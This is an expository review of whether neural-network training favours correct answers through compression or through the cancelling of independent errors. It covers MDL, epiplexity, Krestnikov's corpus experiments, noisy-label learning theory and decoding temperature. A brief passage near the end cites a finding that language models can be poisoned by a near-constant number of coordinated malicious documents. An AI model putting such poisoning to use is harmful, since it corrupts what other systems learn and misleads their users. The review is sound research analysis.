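Yang and colleagues tested whether networks with a lower regret also generalize better. They trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and varied the depth, the batch size, the random seed and two common safeguards against overfitting. On CIFAR-10, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalization gap, the difference between a network's performance on its training images and on new ones. An alternative estimate of how much information the parameters hold about the training set had a correlation of only 0.25 with the gap in loss and 0.08 with the gap in classification errors.

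They also proved that the expected regret is at least as large as the description length of the trained parameters, for a code based on how likely the training procedure is to produce them. The proof needs a condition that fails for networks that fit their training data badly and for networks that memorize too much of it. Three of the CIFAR-100 networks, which got fewer than a quarter of their training labels right, had a negative regret, and a description length can't be negative. Yang and colleagues leave language models to future work. The theory is meant for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, and no model can do that on a corpus that contains two different answers to the same question with nothing to indicate which one will follow.

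### When the ordinary loss does charge for a rule

When a language model learns from solved examples in its prompt, its loss already includes the kind of complexity penalty that MDL requires. The model predicts each example using the ones before it, without changing its parameters, so the sum of its losses over the prompt is a prequential code length with the model itself as the learner. Elmoznino and colleagues conclude that training on many such sequences rewards a network for inferring simple rules from context, because the network can learn a simple rule from few examples.

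This description-length penalty applies to the rule that the network infers from a particular text, not to what it stores in its parameters, where any general preference for correct answers would have to be. The penalty also applies to false rules. If a document's writer always makes the same mistake, the network lowers its loss by inferring the mistake quickly.

### Reasons for doubt

Part of the correlation that Yang and colleagues found follows from the definitions of regret and the generalization gap. A prequential code encodes each label before the network has trained on it, so the label's code length is a test loss. The regret per example is therefore the average test loss over successive stages of training, minus the final training loss. The generalization gap in loss is the final test loss minus the final training loss. These two quantities would tend to rise and fall together even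 if training had no preference for short descriptions.

The evidence from Marty and colleagues is stronger, because they deliberately changed how informative or complicated a feature was and the networks responded as predicted. But their description lengths are measurements of how fast networks learn. The results also fit a simpler account in which networks start with whichever feature they learn fastest and switch once they have seen enough examples to learn a better one. MDL adds a formula that predicts well when the switch happens, but this doesn't show that description length causes it.

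Random labels are a more direct problem for the claim that training minimises description length. Blier and Ollivier point out that image networks can fit randomly assigned training labels with 100% accuracy. Yet almost no random sequence of labels can be compressed, because there are far fewer short programs than sequences. For 50,000 labels in ten classes, fewer than one sequence in a million has a description more than 21 bits shorter than the full 166,000 bits. Memorising the labels moves these bits from the data to the parameters but can't reduce the total.

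A learner that counted both the bits needed to describe its parameters and the bits needed to describe the labels given those parameters would gain nothing by memorizing random labels. When Blier and Ollivier trained a network on random digit labels with the variational method, which counts both, its parameters ended up with no information about the labels. The same kind of network memorized random labels under ordinary training. So ordinary training, if it continues long enough, doesn't minimize the total description length. It may come closer when it stops early, since networks often learn the regular part of noisy labels before they memorize the exceptions.

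Where simplicity bias operates, it can lead a network to the wrong rule. Marty and colleagues mention a standard test in which a network must tell waterbirds from land birds in photographs. Most of the waterbirds appear in front of water, so a network can do well by using the background, but it can then misclassify a duck on a lawn. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a trivial solution to a long-unsolved problem probably relies on a superficial feature of the training data. It proposes detecting such shortcuts with a low-capacity network, on the principle that whatever such a network can learn is suspect.

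Mathematical mistakes can be shortcuts too. A student who expands 3(2x + 5) to 6x + 5 multiplies only the first term in the brackets, which takes fewer steps than multiplying both. A bias towards simple functions could favour this error over the correct answer.

### Short rules that a network can't learn

Kolmogorov complexity allows a program unlimited running time, but a network has to make each prediction with a fixed amount of computation and learn from a limited number of examples. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build such a limit into the two-part code. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T, they take the one that minimizes

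|P| + E[−log₂ P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and X is the data. The length of the winning program is the epiplexity of the data, the amount of structure that a learner with this time limit can extract. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which covers everything that still looks random to that learner. A string of coin tosses has high entropy and almost no epiplexity. A string such as 010101… has very little of either.

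Pseudorandom generators show why the time limit matters. Such a generator is a short program that expands a small seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose a seed of 128 bits produces a million digits. Someone with unlimited time could try all 2¹²⁸ seeds, find the right one, and describe the string by giving the generator and the seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a learner with a realistic time limit, the string has almost the maximum entropy and practically no epiplexity. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

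This affects what "random errors" means. Computer-generated errors normally come from a pseudorandom generator, so the script and its seed form a short description of every error in the corpus. The Kolmogorov complexity of these errors may therefore be almost as low as that of a coherent false rule. They require a long description only for a learner that can't recover the seed. Conversely, a perfectly consistent false rule may look random to a network that can't infer it from the examples. Krestnikov later explored this distinction in an experiment with a learnable selector. A selector is the procedure that determines which of the several possible false answers to a problem appears in the corpus.

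Finzi and colleagues demonstrate the gap between short and learnable with elementary cellular automata. An automaton of this kind is a row of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a rule sets every cell according to its own state and the states of its two neighbors. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so eight bits are enough to specify any of the 256 rules. They trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps from its starting state, with three different rules:

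- With rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, the models soon predicted the outcome almost perfectly. The estimated epiplexity and entropy were both low.
- With rule 30, which produces apparent chaos, the loss made no progress. The outcome looked entirely random to the models.
- With rule 54, which produces shapes that move and collide, the loss kept falling slowly as training continued, and the estimated epiplexity was high.

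All three rules are equally short and perfectly consistent, so these properties were not enough to make a rule learnable. Learnability also depended on how much computation was needed to get from the rule to its result. In a separate experiment with only eight steps of rule 30, models learned to compute the outcome but had persistent trouble working backwards to the starting state.

A learner with limited time may also do best with a model that is longer than the true rule. In tests with rule 54, models that predicted the final state directly gained epiplexity as their computing budget grew. Finzi and colleagues think these models were learning more about the moving shapes and what happens when they collide. Above a certain budget, a model that worked through the intermediate states gave a shorter total description, and the estimated epiplexity dropped abruptly. That model had probably found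 the short rule and was applying it step by step.

These estimates again depend on the method. The area under the loss curve is a convenient but not rigorous measure of epiplexity. A stricter method encodes the training of a student network on text that a teacher network generates. It typically gives values several times smaller, although the two methods rank datasets similarly.

### Separating what generalizes from what is memorized

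Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure learnable structure by comparing training labels with new ones. They take the prequential code length of n training labels and subtract the bits that the finished network would need for n new examples from the same source:

EDL = L_preq − n · L_test

Here L_test is the finished network's average loss on new examples. To calculate regret, Yang and colleagues instead subtract the code length of the training labels. This difference matters when the labels are random.

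Suppose a network trains on 10,000 examples whose labels are drawn at random from four options. Each label takes about two bits to encode when the network first encounters it, for a total of 20,000 bits. After many passes the network has memorized the labels, so encoding them again would take almost no bits, and the regret is close to 20,000 bits. But memorizing old labels doesn't help the network predict new ones, which still take two bits each. Encoding 10,000 new labels would therefore take 20,000 bits, and the excess description length is 20,000 minus 20,000, or zero. If memorizing makes the network overconfident, so that new labels take 2.5 bits each, the excess description length is 20,000 minus 25,000, or −5,000 bits.

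The same reasoning applies to random errors in a mathematical corpus. A network can learn the correct rules, how often errors occur and what forms they take, all of which helps with new problems, but remembering which error occurred in which problem doesn't help. A coherent false rule, by contrast, adds to the excess description length just as a true one does, because it also predicts new answers.

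In one of the toy models that Donoway and colleagues use to illustrate the measure, a rule contributes the number of bits it saves on each example it applies to, multiplied by the fraction of examples it applies to. A rule that saves ten bits on one text in a thousand therefore contributes only 0.01 bits per text. A network may gain very little from learning a short, correct rule about a rare subject.

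The excess description length also changes with the training procedure, even when the data and starting network are the same. So for the compression explanation, a "simple" rule has to be one that a particular network can learn quickly from a particular corpus. This makes the explanation more realistic but harder to test, because how quickly a network learns a pattern also depends on how often the pattern occurs, how much computation it takes and what the network has already learned.

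### Compression inside the network

Some researchers use the word "compression" differently, to mean that a network discards details of its input. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) compare training a language model to making an MP3 file, which saves space by leaving out frequencies that people can't hear. An arithmetic coder, by contrast, has to reproduce every character of the original.

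Their analysis uses the information bottleneck, a theory about what a good internal representation should keep. X stands for the preceding text, Y for the text that follows, and Z for the pattern of activity inside the network. The mutual information I(X;Z) measures how much Z reveals about the preceding text, and I(Y;Z) how much it reveals about what follows. The best representation minimizes

I(X;Z) − β · I(Y;Z)

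where β sets the value of predictive information relative to the cost of keeping detail. Conklin and colleagues score models by the ratio I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z), which approaches 1 as the network comes to keep only the details that help with prediction.

During training, the representations of OLMo2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, first gained information about the text to come and then slowly lost information about the preceding text. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters compressed little in the later stage. Across six families of models, a better ratio between these two kinds of information went with better benchmark results. Most of these measurements use single tokens because tracking whole contexts would have taken too much computation. Earlier studies of small networks had also raised doubts about the theory. In some, the compression stage depended on the network's activation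 function, and others found that networks could generalize without a compression stage.

A network can compress its input, by discarding information about it, without having a short description. Yang and colleagues cite a network layer that memorizes the answer to every training example and still counts as compressed because it discards everything else about the input. The theory needs a correction for such cases, and they prove that the correction can't exceed the description length of the parameters.

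Discarding detail doesn't remove false statements either. The information bottleneck keeps whatever helps predict the text that follows, even if that text is false. If half the pages about Australia's capital name Sydney, a network needs to retain whatever lets it predict "Sydney" half the time, though it can safely discard how each page worded the question.

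## Experiments that tried to isolate description length as the cause

Random errors take more bits to describe than errors that follow one false rule, but the two also differ in other ways. In Krestnikov's early corpora, a random error changed one step of a solution, while a false rule changed about three. With random errors, a model must also divide its probability among many possible wrong answers, whereas a single false rule gives only one. Any of these differences could explain why models favored correct answers when the errors were random but usually did not when the errors followed a rule.

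Krestnikov therefore ran follow-up tests that changed the false answers in smaller steps. The tests measured pair accuracy, which compares the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time, and family share, which compares it with all the wrong answers together. These measures often gave conflicting results.

### Several false rules

In one test, Krestnikov wrote several false rules for each type of problem and picked one at random for each wrong solution. For addition, one false rule might make every sum one too high and another one too low. With more than one false rule, a description of the wrong solutions must also record which rule applies to which problem. The Compression–Consistency Principle therefore predicted no preference for correct answers with one false rule, a preference with two, and a stronger preference with more.

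The March 2026 version of the paper seemed to confirm this. Models with 3.5 million parameters had a pair accuracy of 46.6% with one false rule, 77.6% with two, 82.8% with three, 84.8% with five and 88.3% with ten. Krestnikov called this the "most mechanistically revealing result". In the latest version, pair accuracy still rises, from 47.0% with one rule to 90.1% with ten, but the family share falls from 47.9% to 38.7%.

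With ten rules, the wrong answers together had 61.3% of the family's probability. If the rules gave ten different answers, each had about 6% on average, less than a sixth of the correct answer's share. The correct answer could therefore have the higher probability in nine comparisons out of ten, even though the model was more likely to produce a wrong answer than the correct one. Krestnikov withdrew the test as evidence for compression because dividing the same amount of error among more answers raises pair accuracy even under frequency matching.

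Frequency matching doesn't explain why the family share fell below 50%, but uncertainty might. A model that couldn't solve the problems and spread its probability evenly over the eleven answers would give the correct one 9.1%. A model that spread 28% of its probability this way and otherwise matched frequencies would have a family share of about 38.7%. With one false rule there are only two answers, so a model that couldn't solve the problems would still give the correct one 50%. The family share can therefore fall as rules are added even if the model is no less certain.

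The results of an early experiment with ordinary sentences fit neither compression nor frequency matching. Krestnikov invented a world of 50 animals, plants, minerals and potions governed by 15 rules. Under one rule, certain minerals glow when their temperature exceeds 150. Each rule had a pool of 16 false conclusions, and the corpus used between one and 16 of them.

| False conclusions in use | Pair accuracy (%) |
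|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6 |
| 2 | 39.8 |
| 4 | 50.2 |
| 8 | 51.4 |
| 16 | 60.0 |

Pair accuracy fell when there were two false conclusions. The Compression–Consistency Principle predicts a rise at that point, and frequency matching predicts a jump to nearly 100%. Krestnikov suggested in March that the two false conclusions together competed with the true one. But pair accuracy compares the true conclusion with only one false conclusion at a time, and the true one was twice as common as either. These models had only 3.5 million parameters and may have been responding to differences in wording.

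### One false rule with more constants

Adding rules changes both the length of the false system and the number of wrong answers it can produce. Another test tried to vary length more directly by keeping a single false rule and giving it a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants to draw on. If each constant takes ten bits, the tables take 10, 40, 160 and 640 bits. If models favor correct answers because the false system is longer, that preference should increase as the table gets longer.

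Krestnikov first compared the correct answer with the single false answer that the corpus gave for the same problem. The correct answer's share of their combined probability rose from 55.6% with one constant to 71.8% with 64, as the compression explanation predicts. But the family share, which also counts the answers that the other constants would produce, didn't rise with the length of the table. It was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% for the four table sizes.

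Comparing the correct answer with a single false one has the same weakness as pair accuracy. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and splits the rest evenly among four wrong answers, because it can't predict which of four constants the wrong answer will use. Each wrong answer gets 12.5%, so the correct answer has 80% of the probability in its pair (50 out of 62.5), even though the model gives right and wrong answers equal total probability.

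If the models had no idea which of the 64 constants applied, the figure would be 98.5%. The measured 71.8% suggests that they had partly learned which one to use. Combined with a family share of 51.3%, it implies that on a typical problem the models put about 20% of the probability on the false answer in the corpus and 29% on the 63 others. The rise from 55.6% to 71.8% therefore seems to reflect uncertainty about the constant, and Krestnikov withdrew this test as evidence too.

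The result for one constant remains unexplained. That case has only one possible wrong answer, so the two measures are identical and leaving out other wrong answers can't have produced the 55.6%. The errors also follow a single consistent rule, and the models showed no preference for the correct answer under other rules of this kind.

The false rule may be slightly longer than the true one, for example if it computes the correct answer and then changes it by the constant. A bias towards short rules could then slightly favor the correct answer. But this bias should have had a larger effect with 4, 16 or 64 constants, and the family share was lower in all three cases.

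Correct solutions might also be easier to predict for reasons unrelated to the false rule. In an exploratory test from March, Krestnikov trained models only on wrong solutions, and the models still scored the correct solution higher in 54% to 60% of pairs. One suggested reason was that correct solutions tend to have simpler numbers and shorter expressions. Such an advantage could contribute to the 55.6%, but it doesn't explain why the share was lower with longer tables.

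### Making the choice of error predictable

In August 2026, Krestnikov carried out 81 further training runs. Some varied the selector, which picks the false answer for each problem. In one corpus, the choice was unpredictable. In another, a single digit of the problem determined it. In a third, it followed a short rule that used all the numbers in the problem, but the models never learned that rule. The table gives the results for models with 474 million parameters.

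| What determines the wrong answer | Ideal description of the choices | Could the model predict the choice? | Family share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the problem | Grows with every problem | No | 54.9 |
| One digit | One short rule | Yes | 43.4 |
| All the numbers in the problem | One short rule | No | 54.8 |

The corpus with a short selector rule that the model did not learn gave almost exactly the same result as the corpus with no rule. If the length of the shortest description mattered, its result should have been similar to that of the other corpus with a short rule. The family share was lower only when the model could predict which error would appear. Krestnikov found the same pattern in larger models, up to 3.08 billion parameters, though the largest ones trained on less than half of their corpus.

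The unlearned selector separates description length from predictability, which had always varied together in random and coherent errors. Random errors were long to describe and impossible to predict, while coherent errors were short to describe and fairly easy to predict. The selector has a short description but is unpredictable to the model, and the models treated its errors like random ones.

The unlearned selector followed a short rule, as did the cellular automaton that models couldn't learn to predict. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) points out that transformers, the networks behind most language models, can easily represent multi-step functions but often fail to learn them through gradual adjustment of their parameters. Theorists have recently proved that this kind of training has difficulty with parity, which is whether a row of binary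 digits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Changing any one digit changes the answer, so someone who knows all the digits but one can still only guess. A network that has learned part of the rule therefore predicts no better than one that has learned nothing, and there is little to indicate which way to adjust the parameters during training.

A short rule can be hard to learn if it depends on all the numbers in a problem. *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization* (2024) trained a standard transformer to add 16 numbers modulo 257, which means giving the remainder when their sum is divided by 257. Its answers were close enough to count as correct in 1.3% of cases, about the rate expected from guessing. A different mix of problems and a modified loss raised this to 99.8% with the same number of training examples. The rule was the same in both cases,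 so its length can't explain the improvement.

Similar methods could further test Krestnikov's result by teaching a model the selector it had failed to learn. Its errors would then become predictable, while the rule stayed the same length. If predictability is the cause, the family share should fall from about 55% towards 43%, but if rule length is the cause, it should stay at about 55%.

### Whether any form of description length still fits

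The selector test is evidence against stored length and Kolmogorov complexity as the cause, because neither would distinguish the learned selectors from the unlearned ones. Prequential code length would, because it measures how many bits a particular network needs while it is learning. If each problem has four possible wrong answers, a network that has learned a selector needs no further bits to identify the wrong answer. With a selector it never learns, it keeps using two bits for every wrong answer, as it would with random errors.

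This version of the compression explanation fits how the three corpora grouped, but it is hard to distinguish from the simpler claim that models treat errors differently when they can predict them. Marty and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of handwritten digits by measuring the description lengths separately and using them to predict when networks would switch features. Krestnikov's selector test has no comparable measurement. It also does not explain why the share fell to 43.4% instead of the 50% that frequency matching would give.

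Krestnikov also didn't match the sets of problems across the three conditions, so some of the difference could come from the problems themselves. A selector that depends on one digit may correlate with how hard a problem is to solve, or with how closely its wrong answers resemble the correct one.

Lower confidence could also produce this result. If there were four possible wrong answers, a model that knew nothing would assign the correct answer a probability of 20%. A model that spread 22% of its probability evenly over the five answers and otherwise matched frequencies would have a family share of 43.4%, even if it had no preference for predictable wrong answers.

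This possibility is harder to dismiss because the correct answer still beat the wrong answer that the digit selected in a direct comparison, at 65.1%. A model that had learned the selector perfectly and matched frequencies would have given those two answers equal probability and the other wrong answers none. The two results are consistent if the model still gave some probability to wrong answers that the digit ruled out, because those answers count towards the family share but not in the direct comparison. The lower family share is therefore not evidence that the model came to prefer the selected error to the correct answer.

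### Measuring compression with gzip

None of these tests measured how well the solutions compressed. To measure this, Krestnikov ran gzip on the correct and incorrect solutions from each test set. The March version compared the gap in compressed size with pair accuracy across nine conditions, five of which appear in the table. A positive gap means the correct solutions compressed better.

| Condition | Gap (percentage points of original size) | Pair accuracy (%) |
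|---|---|---|
| One false rule | 0.02 | 47.2 |
| Random errors | 0.12 | 79.5 |
| Two false rules | 0.38 | 77.6 |
| Ten false rules | 0.76 | 88.3 |
| Invented world, random errors | 1.46 | 57.7 |

Across all nine conditions, the rank correlation was 0.68 (p = 0.042), where 1 would mean that the two rankings match exactly. Krestnikov initially offered this as supporting evidence, but the correlation is much weaker in the latest version.

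The correlation was already fragile in the original nine conditions. Four of them came from the test with several false rules, where pair accuracy rises even without a preference. Without those four, the correlation falls to 0.50, and with only five conditions left, chance alone would produce a value at least that high more than a fifth of the time. In the test with several false rules, the gzip gap widens as rules are added but the family share falls, so the relationship is reversed when preference is measured by family share, the better measure.

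Gzip is also a poor substitute for the kind of compression that the hypothesis requires. It saves space mainly by replacing repeated strings of characters, so it can't shorten thousands of different sums by using the one rule that determines their answers. In the invented world, for example, the correct descriptions used many recurring phrases and compressed much better than the incorrect ones, yet the models' preference for them was weak.

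### Solutions that check their own answers

Krestnikov also asked whether a consistent false rule loses its advantage when a solution includes a check. In these chained tasks, the solution to an equation might end by substituting the answer back in and writing down the difference between the two sides. The difference is zero if the answer is correct, but if the answer comes from the false rule, it is some other number that varies from problem to problem. This makes the false rule's consequences harder to predict, even though the rule itself is as short as before.

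If the compression explanation is right, the check should restore the preference for correct answers. In the smallest models, with 3.5 million parameters, pair accuracy was 70.9% with the check and 43.3% for ordinary problems with a false rule. The corresponding figures were 64.2% and 49.6% in models with 12 million parameters, and 60.6% and 51.4% in models with 86 million. When Krestnikov removed the check from the same tasks, the smallest models scored 44.3%, so the check caused the increase.

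Pair accuracy can be misleading because it scores the whole completion, including the check. Suppose a model learns that checks in correct solutions always end in zero, while those in incorrect solutions end in an unpredictable three-digit number. The zero takes almost no bits to encode, and the three-digit number takes about ten. The correct solution would then score better even if the model had assigned both answers equal probability before the check.

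The results for different tasks fit this account. Pair accuracy was highest, at 95.8%, for arithmetic problems that the check worked backwards, where a wrong multiplication often left a fraction. It was lowest, at 37.5%, for predictions from tangent lines. Because these checks are approximate, this was the one kind of task where even a correct solution left a difference, which removed much of its advantage.

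The experiment has no control that separates a change in the model's preference between answers from the description length of the check itself. One control would add checks with equally unpredictable endings to correct and incorrect solutions. Another would train models on the full solutions but score only the part up to the answer. Without such a control, the result doesn't show that checking makes a model more likely to produce the correct answer.

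The decline in larger models is also hard to interpret. Krestnikov suggested that they learn the false rule more easily than the pattern in the checks. But the problem and the false rule determine the difference that a check leaves, so a larger model might predict more of its digits, which would also reduce the correct solution's advantage. The experiment included only two models with 86 million parameters, compared with four at each smaller size, and all of them were trained for the same number of steps.

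An earlier test from March used discrepancies that were easier to predict. One false rule replaced the product ab with a(b − 1), which is always too low by a. Krestnikov added observations to the corpus that revealed this discrepancy, but pair accuracy remained around 49%. A model can learn "too low by a" as part of the false rule. Predictability could explain why this result differs from the one for chained tasks, but the scoring problem affects only the chained tasks, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

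### Which claims survive

The claims that Krestnikov based on these experiments now stand as follows.

| Claim | Current status |
|---|---|
| Training favors correct answers because they compress better | Withdrawn as a finding; kept as the motivation for the experiments |
| A second false rule restores the preference, which shows that description length is the cause | Withdrawn; the family share falls as rules are added |
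| A longer false rule strengthens the preference | Withdrawn; the family share doesn't rise with the number of constants |
| Differences in gzip compression track the preference | No longer supported |
| Checks within a solution restore the preference | Unresolved without the missing control |
| The preference depends on whether the model can predict the error | Supported by the selector test, with the possible confounds of unmatched problems and lower confidence |

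When right and wrong answers are equally common and the errors are unpredictable, models with at least 86 million parameters still give the correct answer somewhat more than half of the family's probability. This preference is nearly always absent when the errors follow one false rule that the model can learn, though the one-constant rule is an exception. The experiments don't establish the cause of these results.

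Krestnikov proposes to resolve the ambiguity in the selector test by rerunning it with matched problems, so that the conditions differ only in how the wrong answers in the corpus are chosen. If the family share again fell only when the model could predict that choice, differences between the problem sets could no longer explain the result. Ruling out lower confidence as well would require reporting the probability the model gives to the correct answer, the selected error and each other possible error. A real shift towards the predictable error would add probability to that error, while lower confidence would spread probability across the other errors.

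## How independent errors cancel without any preference for short descriptions

Suppose ten web pages answer the same question. Three give the correct answer, and the other seven each make a different mistake. The correct answer is the most common one even though most of the pages are wrong, so anyone can find it by counting answers, without considering how many bits each takes to describe. This works because independent mistakes usually differ from each other, which spreads the errors over many answers while the correct responses all agree. Researchers who study noisy data have long relied on this effect, and it is the main rival to the compression explanation.

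Like the compression explanation, this account implies that random errors do little harm and that errors following one false rule do much more, but it doesn't depend on the correct answer being simpler than the errors.

### Labels that are sometimes wrong

Angluin and Laird proved the classical result for yes-or-no questions in *Learning From Noisy Examples* (1988). They illustrate it with a customs official who learns to recognize smugglers from the results of luggage searches. Each reported result is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. The official has a list of N candidate rules, one of which is correct, and chooses the rule that disagrees with the fewest reports.

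The correct rule disagrees only with the mistaken reports, which make up a fraction η of the total. A rule that misclassifies a fraction d of travelers disagrees whenever either the rule or the report is wrong, but not both:

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

When η is below 1/2, the last term is positive, so every wrong rule disagrees with the reports more often on average than the correct one does. At exactly 1/2, the term is zero. Every label is then a fair coin toss, as the textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* explains, and no amount of computation can recover the rule. Above 1/2, the reverse of the correct rule fits the reports best.

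Noise makes the correct rule harder to pick out. Take a rule that misclassifies 10% of travelers. Without noise it disagrees with 10% of the reports and the correct rule with none. At η = 0.4 the figures are 42% and 40%, so the gap is a fifth as large. Random variation in an observed rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting the smaller gap takes 5², or 25, times as many. In general, the cost in data grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². The proof by Angluin and Laird shows that

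m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

examples are enough to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule that misclassifies no more than a fraction ε of travelers. The table uses 1,000 candidate rules, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| Noise rate η | Sufficient number of examples |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,100 |
| 0.2 | 5,900 |
| 0.4 | 53,000 |
| 0.45 | 212,000 |
| 0.49 | 5.3 million |

The official treats all the rules on the list alike, however long they are, but the list has to be limited. The formula contains the logarithm of N, which is proportional to the number of bits needed to pick one rule from the list. If the list contained every possible way of sorting travelers into smugglers and others, some rule would reproduce all the mistaken reports, and the official would choose that one. Errors on different travelers cancel only because no rule on the list can fit all the errors.

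### Errors that agree with each other

An average error rate below one half does not ensure that errors cancel if they concentrate on particular questions. Angluin and Laird give an example with two kinds of item, both of which belong to the category the learner is trying to identify. The first kind makes up 10% of the examples, and 60% of its labels are wrong. The second makes up the other 90%, and 48% of its labels are wrong. The correct rule disagrees with the 49.2% of all labels that are wrong, but a rule that excludes the first kind disagrees with only 47.2% and so fits best. Similarly, a popular misconception can be the most common answer to its own question even if most answers to most questions are correct.

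Deliberate errors do more harm than random ones. Angluin and Laird cite a proof by Kearns and Li that, for a very wide range of problems, no learner can guarantee an error rate of ε if an adversary controls a fraction ε or more of the examples. For instance, no learner can guarantee 90% accuracy on these problems if an adversary controls 10% of the data, whereas random noise in 40% of the labels only raises the number of examples required.

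In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) asked what a learner can achieve when a fraction α of the data is genuine and the rest could be anything. If α is one half, the fake data can be a copy of the genuine data with its average shifted, and the learner cannot tell from the data which half is genuine. The learner can still return a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is accurate. This works because fake data that resembles the genuine data can move the answer only slightly, while fake data that differs a lot forms a separate cluster, which the learner can treat as another candidate. The learner then needs roughly log m data points that someone has checked to choose among m candidates.

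When one false rule produces half the answers in a corpus, the learner can identify both rules, but counting can't show which is true. Coordinated falsehoods don't always need to make up half the data to be learned. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that language models can learn from a small number of coordinated malicious documents, and that this number hardly grows with the size of the corpus.

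### Neural networks trained on wrong labels

Angluin and Laird's official can't memorize individual reports, but neural networks can memorize even random labels, as Blier and Ollivier noted. Errors that a network has memorized no longer cancel. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) found in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that networks that had memorized random labels on CIFAR-10 classified only about 10% of new images correctly, no better than guessing. On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a network learned 95.2% of the random labels. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks still fitted all of them, and their error rate on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels.

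Networks tend to learn real patterns before they memorize individual errors, which leaves room for independent errors to cancel first. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted the training labels and then declined. To measure how complicated the network's function was, the researchers also counted the images that a tiny change in the pixels could push into another class. This number rose sharply as the networks moved on from the real patterns to the noise.

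Researchers often cite these results as evidence for simplicity bias, but cancellation could also produce them. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) points out that mislabeled examples pull a network's parameters in inconsistent directions, so their effects partly cancel early in training. Correctly labeled examples of the same class pull in similar directions, so their effects add up. On this view, networks learn a pattern early because many examples share it. A network could then learn a complicated pattern with many examples before a simple one with few.

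*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) tested the limits of this effect by adding randomly labeled images to correctly labeled ones.

| Dataset | Random labels per correct label | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 70% (correct class among the top five guesses) |

The label frequencies make the MNIST result less surprising. A random label is correct one time in ten, so on average 11 of every 101 labels are correct, while each of the nine wrong digits gets 10. A network that matched these frequencies would give the correct digit a probability of 10.9% and each wrong digit 9.9%. It would still score 100%, because accuracy depends only on which digit gets the highest probability. High accuracy after training on noisy labels is therefore not evidence that a network has moved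 probability from wrong answers to correct ones.

Rolnick and colleagues also made some wrong labels more common than others, with 20 noisy labels for each correct one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under evenly spread noise until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one. As in the theory, more noise required more data. Reaching 90% accuracy on MNIST took about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels for each, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Larger batches also helped, probably because each update averages over more examples. In a simulation of infinitely large batches, adding noise no longer reduced accuracy.

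If the labels of each image were counted separately, some wrong digit would usually come out ahead. The experiment reused the same images with different labels, and with 100 random labels per image, the count for each digit typically varies by about three in either direction. That variation is larger than the correct digit's expected lead of 11 to 10. The network must therefore have combined evidence from many images of the same digit, which is possible only because those images look alike. Similarly, correct answers to different questions can reinforce each other only if some learnable pattern connects them.

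### Random text in language-model training

Recent experiments have extended this research to language models, mostly by adding gibberish to the training text. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained 124-million-parameter models with GPT-2's design on web text mixed with random tokens. The loss on clean text rose by only 0.2% when 5% of the training data was noise, and by about 1% when 20% was noise. Simple classifiers built on the models' internal features averaged 71.2% on four text-classification tests when the models were trained without noise, and 71.3% when they were trained with 20% noise.

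More computation doesn't remove the problem. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) added uniformly random noise to the training data of models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters. The noise sometimes made the loss diverge, meaning that it rose instead of falling and training failed. How often this happened depended on the type and amount of noise and on model size.

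Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, suspected that models waste effort modeling noise. They measured how strongly random tokens drew on earlier random tokens through attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens. They then briefly warmed up models on artificial sequences that looked random but had some learnable structure. During later training on noisy text, these models gradually reduced the attention between random tokens. With 15% noise, a 1-billion-parameter model warmed up on 65 million tokens reached an ordinary model's final loss with 49% less natural text. In tests on a smaller model, a warm-up on tokens with no structure made almost no difference.

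These experiments show that random noise can do little harm to a language model, but they provide little evidence about contradictory answers. Ru and colleagues explain their results by assuming that clean text and gibberish never begin the same way. A model can then recognize gibberish from the preceding tokens and predict it separately from clean text. It can't recognize "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as false in this way, because the sentence is identical to the true one up to the last word.

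### Choosing the likeliest answer

A model that has learned the frequencies in its data can still be more accurate than the data, depending on how it turns probabilities into text. Suppose it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.3 and seven wrong answers 0.1 each. Sampling from these probabilities produces the correct answer 30% of the time, while greedy decoding, which always outputs the most likely answer, produces it every time.

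Most text-generation software has a parameter called the temperature, τ, that allows settings in between. The software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures favor the most likely answer. The table compares the seven scattered errors with a single shared error that has the same total probability.

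| Temperature | Correct, with seven errors at 0.1 each | Correct, with one error at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 16% |
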